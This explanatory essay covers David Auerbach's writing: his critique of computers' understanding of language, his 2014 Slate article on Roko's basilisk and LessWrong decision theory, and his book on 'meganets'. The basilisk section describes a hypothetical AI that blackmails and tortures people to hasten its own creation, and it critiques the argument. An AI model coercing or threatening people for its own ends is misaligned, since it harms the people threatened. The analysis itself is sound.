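# David Auerbach on Roko's basilisk, LessWrong and uncontrollable "meganets"

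## Auerbach's career and his account of what computers cannot understand

David Auerbach is an American writer and former software engineer who writes about computers, the internet and their effects on their users. After Yale, he worked on Microsoft's Messenger service in the late 1990s, and then at Google until 2008. According to Hachette Book Group's author biography, *David B. Auerbach*, he was the online magazine Slate's technology columnist from 2013 to 2016. In 2014 he wrote a Slate article about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it. He later published two books, *Bitwise* (2018), which is part memoir and part history of programming, and *Meganets* (2023), which is about data networks so large and fast that he thinks even their owners do not control them.

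An episode from Auerbach's years at Microsoft suggests where his views come from. In the summer of 1999, his team was trying to make MSN Messenger exchange messages with its rival, AOL Instant Messenger. According to Engadget's *Here's how Microsoft tried to win the early instant messaging wars* (2014), at one point AOL would break the connection by morning and Auerbach would fix it by evening. The contest ended in August, when AOL introduced a security flaw that Microsoft could not work around. Throughout, people were typing the same sort of messages to their friends, and only the technical format around them changed. A program written for one format cannot process a slightly different one, whereas a human reader would have guessed what it meant.

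### Counting words instead of understanding them

Auerbach made the general case in "The Stupidity of Computers", an essay for the magazine n+1. He dates it to 5 July 2012 in *Publications*, the list of writings on his website, though n+1 had put about a third of it online some months earlier. The essay begins with what computers do well. In the opening passage, which he quotes in *New Articles on Computers and Culture*, Auerbach writes that the great achievements of computer science are methods such as Quicksort, which puts a list in order, and that they carry out exactly specified tasks on exactly specified data. He argues that computers run into trouble when nobody can specify the task.

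In *The Stupidity of Computers*, Auerbach considers how a program could find out what a web page is about. He concludes that it should look for words that are uncommon in general but unusually common on that page. Simply picking the most common word would return "the" for most English pages, and rare words like "myxomatosis" are a better guide. Readers discussed this example in detail after mgunes (2014) posted the piece to the programmers' forum Hacker News.

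Search engineers have a standard formula for this, called tf-idf. They multiply the number of times a word occurs on the page by log(N/n), where N is the number of pages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million pages, "the" may occur eighty times on the page, but nearly every other page has it too, so log(N/n) and the score are both about zero. If "myxomatosis" occurs five times on the page and only ten pages contain it, its score is 5 × log₁₀(100,000), or 25. The program correctly identifies the page's topic as myxomatosis, a disease of rabbits, without any information about what a rabbit is.

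Auerbach's strongest claim about computers' abilities concerns conversation, which is harder to handle by counting. Ordinary sentences are full of ambiguity, and people resolve it with what they know about the world. His example is "I will go to the store if you do." He takes the natural meaning to be that I will go only if you come along at the same time, but the grammar equally allows us to go on different days. A program would first have to turn the sentence into a logical form and then work out which situation it describes. SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program of around 1970, managed both steps with commands such as "pick up a big red block" because its whole world consisted of colored blocks and a few ways to move them.

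A reader named Tom Lord disputed this picture of language in a long comment on *I'm with stupid*, a blog post in which the writer Nicholas Carr had quoted the essay with approval. Lord complained that Auerbach first treats the meaning of a sentence as another sentence, then as a state of affairs. Following Wittgenstein, Lord preferred to look at how people use language. On that view, the Google search box has a small language of its own, which Google's program understands perfectly. Lord's criticism of Auerbach's wording seems fair, but it weakens the practical point less, because someone who types a full question into a search engine wants it answered without having to learn a small language first.

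According to Auerbach, the successful companies got around the problem. *Will We Mold Ourselves To Match Our Data?* (Stanley, 2012), a response to his essay written for the American Civil Liberties Union, recounts its history of search. Yahoo had people sort websites into categories by hand, and Ask Jeeves tried to interpret questions in plain English. Google beat both by ranking pages by the links between them. A page ranks high if other high-ranking pages link to it. The results seem to reflect an understanding of the pages, but the calculation doesn't interpret their text.

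Auerbach opens the essay with a mistake by Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Given the clue "What grasshoppers eat", Watson answered "Kosher". The system's design helps explain this answer. According to *Explaining Watson Polymath Style*, Watson generated candidate answers from the titles of documents, looked for supporting evidence and rated that evidence with more than 400 scorers. Jewish dietary law forbids insects in general but makes an exception for certain locusts, a kind of grasshopper. Articles on kosher food are therefore likely to mention grasshoppers and eating close together, so a document titled "Kosher" would be a natural candidate with plenty of supporting text.

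That route is a guess that builds on a Hacker News reader's remark, but it fits Watson's design. The keywords match and the relation between them is backwards, since the articles are about people eating grasshoppers. "Kosher" also isn't a food. After the *Jeopardy!* match, a writer for The New Atlantis called Watson essentially search-engine technology with some basic language processing, and pointed out that most clues contain keywords you could look up. The grasshopper clue is a case where looking up the keywords goes wrong. It illustrates how Watson failed, but it is a single error by a machine that won the match, so it isn't evidence of how often Watson failed.

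### Where the categories come from

If a program cannot work out what things are, people have to label them for it. They usually do this with an ontology, which in computing means a fixed set of categories and relations that a program uses to sort things. Facebook users list their employer, school and relationship status. Dating sites ask for similar labels, Amazon groups its goods into departments, and Twitter users invented the hashtag. A computer can process these labels easily because people have already done the interpreting.

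In *Is Social Science a Joke?*, Auerbach repeats the essay's example of researchers who had computers sort blogs into groups. People had chosen the groups and decided which blogs belonged in them. They "then told the computers to confirm their judgments", as Auerbach puts it, and the computers did. The result reflects the researchers' own judgments, though it looks like a discovery about blogs.

*"The Stupidity of Computers" Blog and Review* (2014), a summary of the essay, retells Auerbach's example of the harm a bad category can do on its own. Amazon's system equated gay-themed books with pornography and lowered their rankings. But Auerbach is more worried about categories that spread from one site to another. Search engines crawl Wikipedia and Amazon, Facebook infers further labels from what it finds, and other sites treat somebody's offhand choice as fact.

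Freebase, which is not Auerbach's own example, followed this route closely. Metaweb launched it in 2007 as an open database of facts, and anyone with a free account could edit an entry or link it to others, much as on Wikipedia. Google then bought it and used it to power the Knowledge Graph, the system Google uses to answer factual questions for millions of people. If a volunteer had listed a singer under one profession and left out another, the next Freebase user could have changed the entry. Once Google displays the same entry as an answer, readers cannot see who chose the profession or what the alternatives were. *OK Google, What Is Your Ontology?*, a 2018 study of the Knowledge Graph, had to reconstruct the old Freebase to get even a glimpse of the categories inside Google's closed system.

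The case supports Auerbach on copying but fits less well with his claim that the web hardens "top-down taxonomies". Freebase's categories came largely from volunteers and became top-down only when a large company adopted them.

Keeping more of one's life online is convenient, but it requires fitting into the categories that computers use. In the last step of his argument, Auerbach expects people to see themselves more and more in terms of these categories and to conform to them willingly, which he calls a "flattening of the self". He writes of computers that "their dumbness will become ours". He argues that people in the twentieth century came to think of themselves as having no fixed essence, and that they will now think of themselves as examples of types.

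Several readers answered that none of this is new. Stanley pointed to bureaucracies, which have sorted people into categories for centuries, and to the factory clock, which got whole populations used to living by the minute. Lord cited Foucault on religion, schools and demographics. Auerbach had already conceded part of this. In a March 2012 comment under his own post about the essay, he wrote that long before computers existed, people needed reminding how contingent their classifications are. In the social science piece, he adds that formal labelling differs from everyday labelling only in degree.

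The claim therefore has to rest on scale, with more systems sorting more of life and people having less chance to argue. A reader on Hacker News thought the trend ran the other way, because British education used to offer one official series of exams and the internet has added online courses, Wikipedia and much else, so people now choose among many competing schemes. This makes "flattening" a hard word to defend. Auerbach could answer that someone who picks from twenty schemes is still describing themselves in somebody else's terms, but that is a weaker claim than the one in the essay.

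### *Bitwise* and the labels in software

*Bitwise*, which shares its name with the Slate column, takes up the same theme through Auerbach's own life with computers. e-flux's *How a Child's Growing Mind Is Not Like a Computer* describes it as a book about how programming languages made Auerbach fascinated with the world, and how they classify and constrain it. Both the fascination and the constraint come from the programmer having to declare what kind of thing something is, and which values it can take, before a program can do anything with it. If a form offers four options for relationship status, a person whose situation fits none of them will pick the nearest one or leave the field blank. Every later program that reads the record will treat that choice as the truth.

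The New York Times has credited Auerbach with bringing smiley-face emoticons to America during his time on Messenger. A menu of emoticons sorts moods into a fixed set of categories, as do the five reactions (love, laughter, surprise, sadness and anger) that Facebook added to its "like" button in 2016. Two days before Literary Hub ran an extract from *Bitwise* in August 2018, Auerbach published an article titled "How Facebook Has Flattened Communication", which reuses the verb "flatten" from the 2012 essay. Another extract, in the Boston Review, compares the computer with Auerbach's infant daughter as he watches her grow up.

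In a short 2019 essay, Auerbach places this in a longer history, arguing that the quest for computation began as a search for a universal language that would end ambiguity and misunderstanding. On that account, the rigid form with four options does what the founders of the field hoped for, since it leaves out ambiguity.

Reviewers mostly liked the book. Jo Livingstone, in The New Republic, recommended it to readers who want to understand themselves as data points and as human beings, but found the tone unfeeling at times. That criticism carries some weight because the book is about what formal descriptions leave out. Kirkus Reviews valued Auerbach as the rare engineer who also knows literature and philosophy.

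### The 2012 claims in late 2026

Auerbach's claim about ability no longer holds. He wrote that computers "can't understand a simple English conversation", but by late 2026 they routinely hold such conversations. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from vast amounts of text to continue a text, and its makers do not give it a list of the kinds of things that exist. It can use context to interpret the sentence about the store, and explain the other reading if someone asks. It can also say what grasshoppers eat and explain what is wrong with "Kosher". People even describe the software they want in plain English and get working programs back.

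One reader on Hacker News objected in 2014 that Auerbach was reasoning from "cannot do X yet" to "never". Stanley, writing two weeks after the date Auerbach gives for the essay, suspected that computers would "come to us" through more number-crunching on raw data. That is roughly what happened. Auerbach had described statistics as the way companies avoided the problem of meaning, but computers eventually overcame it by using statistics on a far larger scale.

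According to Stanley's summary, Auerbach held that resolving the ambiguities of language requires understanding how the world works. Language models now resolve them, so either the models have something that can be called understanding or Auerbach was wrong about what the task requires. People still disagree about which is true, but the forecast was wrong either way.

His remark that computers do not invent new categories is also dated, though less so. The Hacker News readers brought up NELL, a program that read the web and extended its own ontology with a reported accuracy of 87 percent. NELL also classified internet cookies as baked goods, and then put computer files in the same category. Present models rarely make this mistake because they use the surrounding words to distinguish the two kinds of cookie. But they learn from text that people wrote, including its received ideas, so Auerbach's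 worry that old categories will harden is less dated.

The claim that classification changes the people classified never depended entirely on what computers can do. Auerbach argued that because computers cannot meet us in our world, we must adjust ours to them. That premise no longer holds, which removes one reason to conform, since a person can now describe an odd situation in their own words and a computer can interpret it. But insurers, employers and advertisers have their own reasons for sorting people, chiefly to compare them, and a language model can read the free description and fill in the boxes itself.

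That is closer to what Stanley feared in 2012, when he expected data mining to do the sorting for us and to judge us by it in unpredictable ways. It also changes Auerbach's mechanism, because people can only conform to a label they have seen. If the label is somewhere in a company's records, they have to guess what the system rewards, and it is hard to say whether guessing makes people more alike or just more anxious. To find out, someone would have to compare how people describe themselves before and after a platform introduces a set of categories. The claim is plausible but still open, because Auerbach's essay contains predictions of this kind of change and the replies to it contain historical parallels, but neither has measurements.

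In his March 2012 comment, Auerbach wrote that the movement towards classification "cannot be turned back", and that programmers now had a responsibility to make it as evident as possible that the categories could have been different. That was at least feasible with Freebase, because its categories were written down and an outsider could reconstruct them years later. A language model's associations are spread over billions of numbers, so there is no comparable list to publish.

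## The 2014 Slate article on Roko's basilisk and LessWrong

Auerbach's best-known article is "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", which Slate published in July 2014. It is about LessWrong, a community blog on rationality and AI risk that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and a post that Yudkowsky deleted from it. Auerbach explains the reasoning behind the post to general readers and then criticizes the people who took that kind of reasoning seriously. The criticism doesn't depend much on the explanation, so readers can accept either one without the other.

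### The deleted post

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko wrote about the kind of AI that Yudkowsky hoped somebody would build. It would pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Roko's Basilisk*, which reproduces the key passage, Roko suggested that such an AI would want to exist as soon as possible. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about the risks to humanity but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. Fear of this punishment would lead people to give more before the AI existed. The most likely targets would be people who had thought about the argument, since they were best placed to predict what the AI would do. People therefore call the argument a basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

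Roko mentioned that one person at Yudkowsky's research institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had been having terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky replied, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot," and continued partly in capitals. He told readers not to think about superintelligent blackmailers in enough detail to give the blackmailers a motive. He then deleted the post and its discussion and banned the topic. The ban lasted more than five years, according to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*.

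The ban kept LessWrong's users from explaining the affair on their own site, so for several years most people learned about it from RationalWiki, which is hostile to LessWrong. People were already sharing the story a month before Auerbach's article, in a June 2014 MetaFilter thread titled *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*.

### Newcomb's problem

Auerbach first explains the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machines become more intelligent than people and can simulate human minds. If it is coming, much depends on whether the machines are benevolent, and MIRI aimed to ensure that they would be by working towards "friendly AI". He then turns to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about prediction that Yudkowsky developed his own theory of rational choice from.

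Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, gives the standard version of Newcomb's problem. A being called the Predictor offers you two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only box B. The Predictor put the million in box B if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. The Predictor has already gone, and it was right in all thousand games you have watched.

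| | Predictor expected only B | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| You take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the Predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice you make, taking only B has an expected value of p × $1,000,000. Taking both has an expected value of p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000, or $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000. Taking only B is better on average when p is above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. If the Predictor is right 999 times in 1,000, taking only B is worth $999,000 on average and taking both is worth $2,000.

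Two-boxers accept this arithmetic but think it shouldn't use the probability that B is full given that you take it alone, because your choice is only evidence of what the Predictor did earlier and can't change what is in the box. If q is the probability that the million is already there, taking only B is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

A second example in Yudkowsky's paper shows why two-boxers distrust that kind of evidence. In an imagined study, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before 50, compared with 10% of those who don't. But a gene causes both the abscesses and the chewing, and the gum protects people. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die, and among everyone else the figures are 8% and 11%. Someone who treats their choice to chew as evidence that they have the gene will refuse gum that would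 help them, and two-boxers think passing up $1,000 is the same mistake.

Yudkowsky wanted a theory that recommends both chewing the gum and taking only box B. The slogan of timeless decision theory (TDT), according to LessWrong Wiki's *Timeless decision theory*, is that agents should decide as if they were determining the output of the abstract computation they carry out. Two calculators working out 678 × 987, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, will both show 669,186, although neither affects the other. Likewise, if the Predictor made its forecast by working through your reasoning, your choice and the forecast will match because both come from the same computation. Imagining that you take only B and find it empty is like imagining that the two calculators disagree. A gene doesn't work through anyone's reasoning, so TDT recommends chewing the gum, which protects you.

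### Auerbach's version of the theory

Auerbach correctly reports that TDT recommends taking only B. His simplest explanation is that the computer would have to simulate you to predict your choice, so you might be the simulated copy. In that case, your choice will decide what the real you finds in the box.

Yudkowsky's paper also has a simulated chooser, a man called Andy whom the Predictor copies and runs in advance. The simulation makes the prediction match Andy's choice exactly, but Yudkowsky later drops that requirement. A Predictor could get Andy right 999 times in 1,000 without running a copy of him, by ignoring whatever doesn't affect his decision, such as the color of the walls. Similarly, the young Gauss knew that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 without adding them one by one.

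This matters because Auerbach made TDT easier to picture by leaving out its main idea, and his version hardly needs the theory. Suppose you think there is an even chance that you are the simulation, and you want your real counterpart to be rich. Taking only box B then has an ordinary causal effect, worth half of $1,000,000 to your counterpart. Adding box A is worth half of $1,000 to you. A committed two-boxer could agree with that.

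He also says that under TDT you would take only B even after the alien has opened it and shown you that it is empty, an example he adapts from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*. In Yudkowsky's standard problem, the chooser cannot see into box B. Auerbach seems to have conflated TDT with updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai developed after TDT and which leads more directly to the advice about an empty box. An updateless agent chooses the best policy for everything it might observe. If your policy is to leave the $1,000 even when B is visibly empty, a good Predictor will rarely have reason to show you an empty box.

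Auerbach calls timeless decision theory (TDT) an article of faith on LessWrong, but the theory did not stay fixed for long. According to the LessWrong Wiki, Dai's theory outperforms it. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed another theory and compared it with the established causal and evidential theories.

### Why the threat fails

Auerbach adapts Newcomb's problem to the basilisk by changing what is in the boxes. Box A now holds a life devoted to creating the AI, and box B holds either nothing or eternal torment. A person agrees to help create the AI by taking both boxes. If they refuse and take only B, the AI will make sure it contains the torment.

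This comparison hides the weakest step in the argument. In Newcomb's problem, the rule for filling the box is given, and the Predictor follows it before you choose. The basilisk would have to punish you years after your choice, and it would need a reason to. By then it would already exist, so torturing people would use up resources without making its creation happen any earlier. Commenters on LessWrong raised this objection to Roko in 2010, and Yudkowsky called it the most blatant obstacle to the argument on Reddit in 2014.

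TDT complicates the objection, because its followers can keep some bargains that ordinary causal reasoners would break. LessWrong Wiki illustrates this with Alice and a later agent, Bob. Alice has read Bob's source code and knows that he will reward her if she leaves him money and harm her if she doesn't. The threat can then influence her before Bob exists, but only because she knows exactly what he will do. In 2014, Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get into Alice's position even by trying.

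An AI in Bob's position would also do best if people believed its threat without the AI having to carry it out. People would decide whether to give in based on what they believed at the time, and torturing anyone afterwards would not change their decision.

Suppose the AI gains b from each person who helps it and loses c for each person it punishes, and that a fraction r of people help because of its threat of punishment. A policy of punishing everyone else gains the AI rb − (1 − r)c per person. If nobody gives in, r is zero and the AI loses c per person, so it has no reason to adopt the policy. Yudkowsky had already given this answer in his angry 2010 comment, where he wrote that the obvious thing to do was to accept bargains that benefit both sides and ignore all blackmail.

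Later, discussing a different problem, Yudkowsky described a softer rule. Two people have $10 to divide, and one demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the person making the demand gets, on average, slightly less than the $5 a fair split would give.

According to LessWrong Wiki, nobody has formally shown that theories like TDT give in to blackmail, or worked out a full theory of agents that are immune to it. Auerbach writes that if you have committed to TDT, thinking about such a trade "literally makes it more likely to happen". This assumes that a follower of TDT would give in to blackmail, which is the point in dispute. His assumption is understandable, though, because Yudkowsky had warned that thinking about the blackmailers in detail would give them a motive.

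### Who believed it

The main reply to the article was *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* by Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI. Bensinger complained that Auerbach describes LessWrong's users as "freaked out" without saying how many of them believed the argument. Auerbach says only that "at least some of the LessWrong members" accept the preconditions. Other users had promptly rejected the argument.

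In a 2016 survey, 1,469 readers of LessWrong and related blogs answered a question about whether Roko's argument was correct. Of these, 75 thought it was correct, 339 thought it was correct but that its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons, and 1,055 thought it was wrong. About one in five respondents had felt some anxiety about it, but only 93 of 1,518 had worried about it for a day or more. The respondents were volunteers and the survey came six years after the post, so it could have missed people who had left in distress. Even so, Auerbach's article gives a false general impression, although its "at least some" is literally true.

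RationalWiki partly answers Bensinger by arguing that LessWrong's core contributors disown the basilisk but hold the beliefs Roko built it from. But those beliefs don't include the one Roko's argument most depends on, that the AI would actually carry out the punishment.

Auerbach also repeats a friend's remark that believing in the basilisk may be a "referendum on autism". Bensinger reasonably objected to this unkind remark. In the 2016 survey, autistic respondents were somewhat more likely than others to have felt anxious about the basilisk, but anxiety disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder made a much larger difference.

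Bensinger also points out that Roko was arguing that nobody should build such an AI, because it might behave like this. Many people wrongly believe that he was trying to frighten readers into donating. When a commenter said that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko replied "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks". Auerbach's phrase "evil machine overlord" is misleading because the AI in the post was meant to be benevolent. Roko objected that a benevolent AI might still decide that torture was worth it.

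### Why Yudkowsky deleted it

In his 2014 explanation on Reddit, Yudkowsky admitted that he "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He said he had never thought the argument was correct, but he was shocked that Roko, believing he had found an idea that would get people tortured, had immediately published it. Yudkowsky also feared that some variant of the idea might work even though this one did not. He treated all such ideas as possible information hazards, meaning information that can harm people just by being known. Since reading about them did nobody any good, he saw no reason to leave the post up.

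Yudkowsky gave this account four years later, when the ban had already embarrassed him, so it deserves some caution. The original comment supports part of it. Even while shouting, he wrote that he doubted anyone foolish enough to think about the blackmailers knew the necessary detail, and that he wasn't sure he did either. But he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive to do terrible things, so readers could reasonably conclude that he took the danger seriously.

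Auerbach was more careful than many who retold the story in explaining why Yudkowsky censored the topic. He wrote that Yudkowsky did so because he thought the idea was dangerous, not because he thought the basilisk "exists or will exist". That is close to Yudkowsky's own account, although it leaves out the distinction between Roko's argument and some undiscovered version of it.

The ban failed to protect people. It made the post famous and left worried LessWrong readers with nowhere on the site to talk about it. The person who started RationalWiki's article on the basilisk did so because such readers kept writing in, obsessing over an idea they knew was silly.

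### The criticism of the community

Auerbach was worried about Yudkowsky and his allies, though he did not expect MIRI to create a basilisk or a friendly god. They were attracting prestige and money, mainly from rich people in technology such as Peter Thiel. He thought that messianic ambitions, a belief in one's own infallibility and "a lot of cash" never work out well together, whatever the ideology.

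MIRI was clearly ambitious, since it wanted to steer the future of the human species. The evidence on whether Yudkowsky believed himself infallible is mixed. In a 2010 comment he wrote as if he expected obedience, but he expressed doubt in the same comment and later called his behavior foolish. On money, Auerbach was writing about large donors. Others accused MIRI of raising funds through fear of the basilisk, but he did not. In the 2016 survey, people who thought the argument was correct were about twice as likely as others to have given to MIRI, but their reported donations came to only about $6,600, roughly 5% of the total. People who worry about AI in general are more likely both to donate and to take Roko seriously, which could explain the difference in donation rates.

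His other charge concerns utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for everyone. Yudkowsky had argued that one person being tortured for 50 years would be better than a large enough number of people each getting a dust speck in the eye. If a speck does harm s and the torture does harm T, the specks are worse in total once the number of people exceeds T/s. This conclusion is hard to avoid if small harms to different people can be added up without limit. Many philosophers deny that they can, because no one in the crowd suffers anything comparable to torture.

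Auerbach fears that people who reason like this will think themselves above ordinary morality, and might decide that a troublesome columnist is worth sacrificing. He ends by jokingly begging Yudkowsky not to torture him. But ranking two imaginary outcomes is very different from harming a real critic, and the article has no example of anyone at LessWrong going from one to the other. Yudkowsky also denied that an AI that threatened people with torture could be friendly. Oddly, Roko was on Auerbach's side. He called the AI's punishments unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian", and thought this was a good reason not to build it.

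### The article's influence

Slate's article took the basilisk to a far larger audience than LessWrong or RationalWiki had. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a scholarly paper on singularity thought experiments as a form of religion, lists the article among its references. Later journalists explained the basilisk in the same way as Slate. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* raises the possibility of blackmail and then explains it with Newcomb's boxes, although the writer could have found that comparison elsewhere.

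In a particularly enduring sentence, Auerbach wrote that, according to Yudkowsky, Roko had given several LessWrong users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. The 2010 exchange mentions one person with nightmares. Last Word on Nothing, a science blog, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the post did psychological damage to at least some readers, which supports "several" but not "the point of breakdown".

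In July 2026 the sentence reappeared in West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, which quotes Carl Brown of the channel Internet of Bugs. Brown uses Auerbach's words against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book on AI risk that Yudkowsky co-wrote. He concedes that some people in that camp reject every version of the basilisk, but still treats the story as a sign of how much power they attribute to a future AI. That may be a fair point about their imagination, but it has no bearing on the book's argument, which doesn't depend on an AI punishing anyone for the past.

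A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk* wrongly presents as Auerbach's own the view that the singularity and the basilisk bring about "the equivalent of God itself". In Slate, he was describing and mocking what LessWrong's posters believed about the singularity.

The same article connects the basilisk with the Zizians, a group that broke away from the rationalist community. Prosecutors have charged several of its members with murder. In the article, Anna Salamon, director of the Center for Applied Rationality, says that the belief that AI will bring either utopia or death for everybody is already "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Because she is inside the community, her remark supports Auerbach's worry about messianic thinking better than anything in his own article. But the Zizians were a handful of people who had fallen out with the institutions Auerbach was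 criticizing, and they lacked those institutions' rich donors.

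## Why Auerbach says no one controls meganets

Nine years after mocking LessWrong's users for fearing a godlike machine, Auerbach argued in *Meganets* (2023) that people had already lost control to much less intelligent systems. *Interview with David Auerbach and Review of 'Meganets'*, published in the newsletter Taboo, quotes his view that the genuine threat to self-determination "relies not on superpowerful AI" but on the impulses of large groups of people, which fairly simple programs organize. He calls the resulting networks "meganets," and his examples include Facebook, Bitcoin, online games and India's national identity system.

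Auerbach thinks most critics of technology companies wrongly assume that a company such as Facebook could clean up its network if it cared less about profit. He bases this partly on his years as an engineer. In an extract from the book, he writes that he and his colleagues controlled the code, but not the people using it or the data those people entered. He also argues that Google failed to build a popular social network despite having hundreds of millions of users, so there is little reason to think Facebook controls its own users any better. This argument is weaker, because Google+'s failure to attract people is little evidence of whether a company can control a network that people do use.

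### How a meganet works

Auerbach defines a meganet as a "persistent, evolving, and opaque data network that controls how we see the world". According to a review by The Gospel Coalition, he means that it is persistent because it never goes offline and nobody resets it, evolving because users and programmers constantly change it, and opaque because it is often impossible to find out why it behaved as it did. A meganet consists of the machines that run the algorithms, the organization that maintains them, and the users, who alter the network by using it.

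Suppose someone posts a false rumor on a social network at noon. The program shows it to fifty friends, and ten comment, several to say it is wrong. That is a high rate of comments, so the program raises its estimate of how much attention such posts will get and shows the rumor to five hundred more people. Some share it. Others write their own posts about it, and the reactions to those change the estimates again. By the time a moderator opens the original at three o'clock, the program is ranking copies and replies using the updated estimates, and deleting the original does not remove the copies.

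Auerbach says that users partly author the algorithms, in the sense that they supply the data that determines what the code does, though they don't rewrite the code itself. The same thing happens more slowly in search. According to *You think someone's in control of the internet*, a summary by Auerbach's publisher, Hachette Book Group, websites rewrote their pages to rank higher on Google, so Google's results began to shape the web that Google was trying to measure.

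Auerbach attributes the loss of control to volume, velocity and virality. Volume is the large amount of data, velocity is the speed at which hundreds of millions of people change it, and virality is the feedback through which changes cause further changes. The Taboo reviewer regretted that the book leaves out the mathematics, but a simple model shows why virality makes events hard to predict. Suppose each person who shares a post leads an average of r others to share it. One original sharer then leads to an average of rⁿ sharers in the nth round. The fiftieth round has about 117 sharers on average if r is 1.1, but the post has almost certainly died out by then if r is 0.9. Someone looking at the first few dozen shares would struggle to tell the two posts apart.

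This is why Auerbach compares meganets to the weather, which meteorologists can describe and people can prepare for, but which nobody expects to debug. He told Koetsier in *Artificial intelligence out of control?* that programmers used to be able to track down bugs and fix them one by one, and that Windows became more stable between version 3.1 and XP. He sees no similar progress in social networks, because the next problem appears while the company is still dealing with the last one.

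Reviewers mostly accepted this diagnosis. Publishers Weekly's *Meganets* (2022) found the analysis stimulating, and Kirkus Reviews' *Meganets* agreed that the companies lacked control despite their armies of programmers. Jacobs's New York Times review, *Meaner than the metaverse* (2023), called the book "deeply interesting" but hard to follow in places. Much of the disagreement about the diagnosis comes from what "control" means. An owner who cannot predict what users will do may still be able to remove their posts, and one who can do neither may still be able to change how the network works.

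### Predicting the next event

The people in charge did not foresee, for example, the rise in the share price of GameStop, an American chain of video game shops. In January 2021, users of WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum, encouraged one another to buy GameStop shares while professional investors were betting that the price would fall. The rising price brought more people to the forum, and some of the professionals had to buy shares to limit their losses, which pushed the price up further.

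The stock closed at $17.25 on 4 January and at $347.51 on 27 January, a twentyfold rise in just over three weeks, and briefly reached $483 the next day. The largest one-day rise in the closing price was about 135%. Accounts of the book exaggerate these figures. The Taboo reviewer has the price going from $17 to $500, and Law & Liberty's *The Digital Forces Commandeering Human Life* has it rising 1,500% overnight.

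Auerbach stresses that there was no conspiracy. Keith Gill, who had promoted the stock on YouTube, told Congress that he simply liked it, and the forum's users discussed their plans in the open. Neither the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market, nor the investors who had bet against GameStop could control the event. But Auerbach goes too far when he tells the Taboo interviewer that only a police state could stop people from driving up a share price like this. On 28 January, Robinhood and several other brokers interrupted the rise by stopping their customers from buying more GameStop shares. The customers were furious, but the price closed 44% below the previous day's.

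This kind of unpredictability is also older than computers. In The New Atlantis' *Digital Appeasement* (2023), Bonnie Kristian asks how a meganet differs from a worldwide market. She cites "I, Pencil", a well-known essay about how people around the world contribute to making a pencil though nobody directs the whole process. She also doubts that the stories in Auerbach's first chapter show a "world too big to know". In one of them, Singapore's government kept control of its Covid-19 tracing app but broke its promise to use it only for public health when it let the police use the data.

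Auerbach answers the question about markets by saying that a meganet needs algorithms as well as people, and that the combination is faster and potentially more explosive than an ordinary economy. When the Taboo interviewer asked about high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, he said that it probably counted too. His definition would therefore cover only part of the stock market. Meganets and ordinary markets differ in degree, but the difference matters in practice because a regulator has fewer options when a bubble grows in three weeks than when it takes a year.

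### Policing every item

Auerbach is more convincing when he says that companies cannot find and remove every bad item. In an example from his publisher's summary, sellers imitate Amazon's own brands, such as AmazonBasics, and Amazon has not managed to stop them. Greed is an unlikely explanation, because the fakes harm Amazon itself. Jacobs repeats a smaller example from the book, in which Auerbach waited more than five years for Amazon to tell him that a copy of a Georgian novel was available, but the page turned out to be for an edition that never existed.

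Facebook has a similar problem on a larger scale. In October 2020 it had more than 35,000 people working on safety and security (Rosen, 2020, *Preparing for Election Day*). About 1.8 billion people used Facebook every day, or roughly 50,000 for each of those workers. Facebook relied on programs to do much of the searching for harmful content, and they missed most of it. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* cites internal estimates that the company deleted less than 5% of the hate speech on its site.

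In a 2021 memo to its staff, Facebook gave a more flattering figure: the prevalence of hate speech was about 0.05%, meaning it made up five of every 10,000 views of content. Both figures can be right. If a program rates a post as probably hateful, Facebook can move it down the feed, where few people will see it, without deleting it. Facebook could therefore reduce how much hate speech people saw even though it could not find every instance.

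According to Auerbach, Facebook's executives knew they lacked control. In *Meganets*, his summary of the book's main points, he describes an internal memo from 2020, when critics were complaining about far-right material on the site. One aim of the memo was to limit the "meme" that Facebook could not control its systems or was slow to spot abuse. He says the executives worried about this idea because it was true, but a company would want to discourage it either way, so the memo is weak evidence. The documents that a former employee gave to Congress in 2021 are more useful. The Associated Press concluded from them, in a report in Fortune (2021), that the company was "losing control of Facebook the product", but also that it often lacked the will to act.

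He also says that in the same year Facebook banned all political advertising in the run-up to the presidential election and stopped users from forwarding links to more than five people. He argues that Facebook would not have needed such crude rules if it could tell misleading ads or links from accurate ones.

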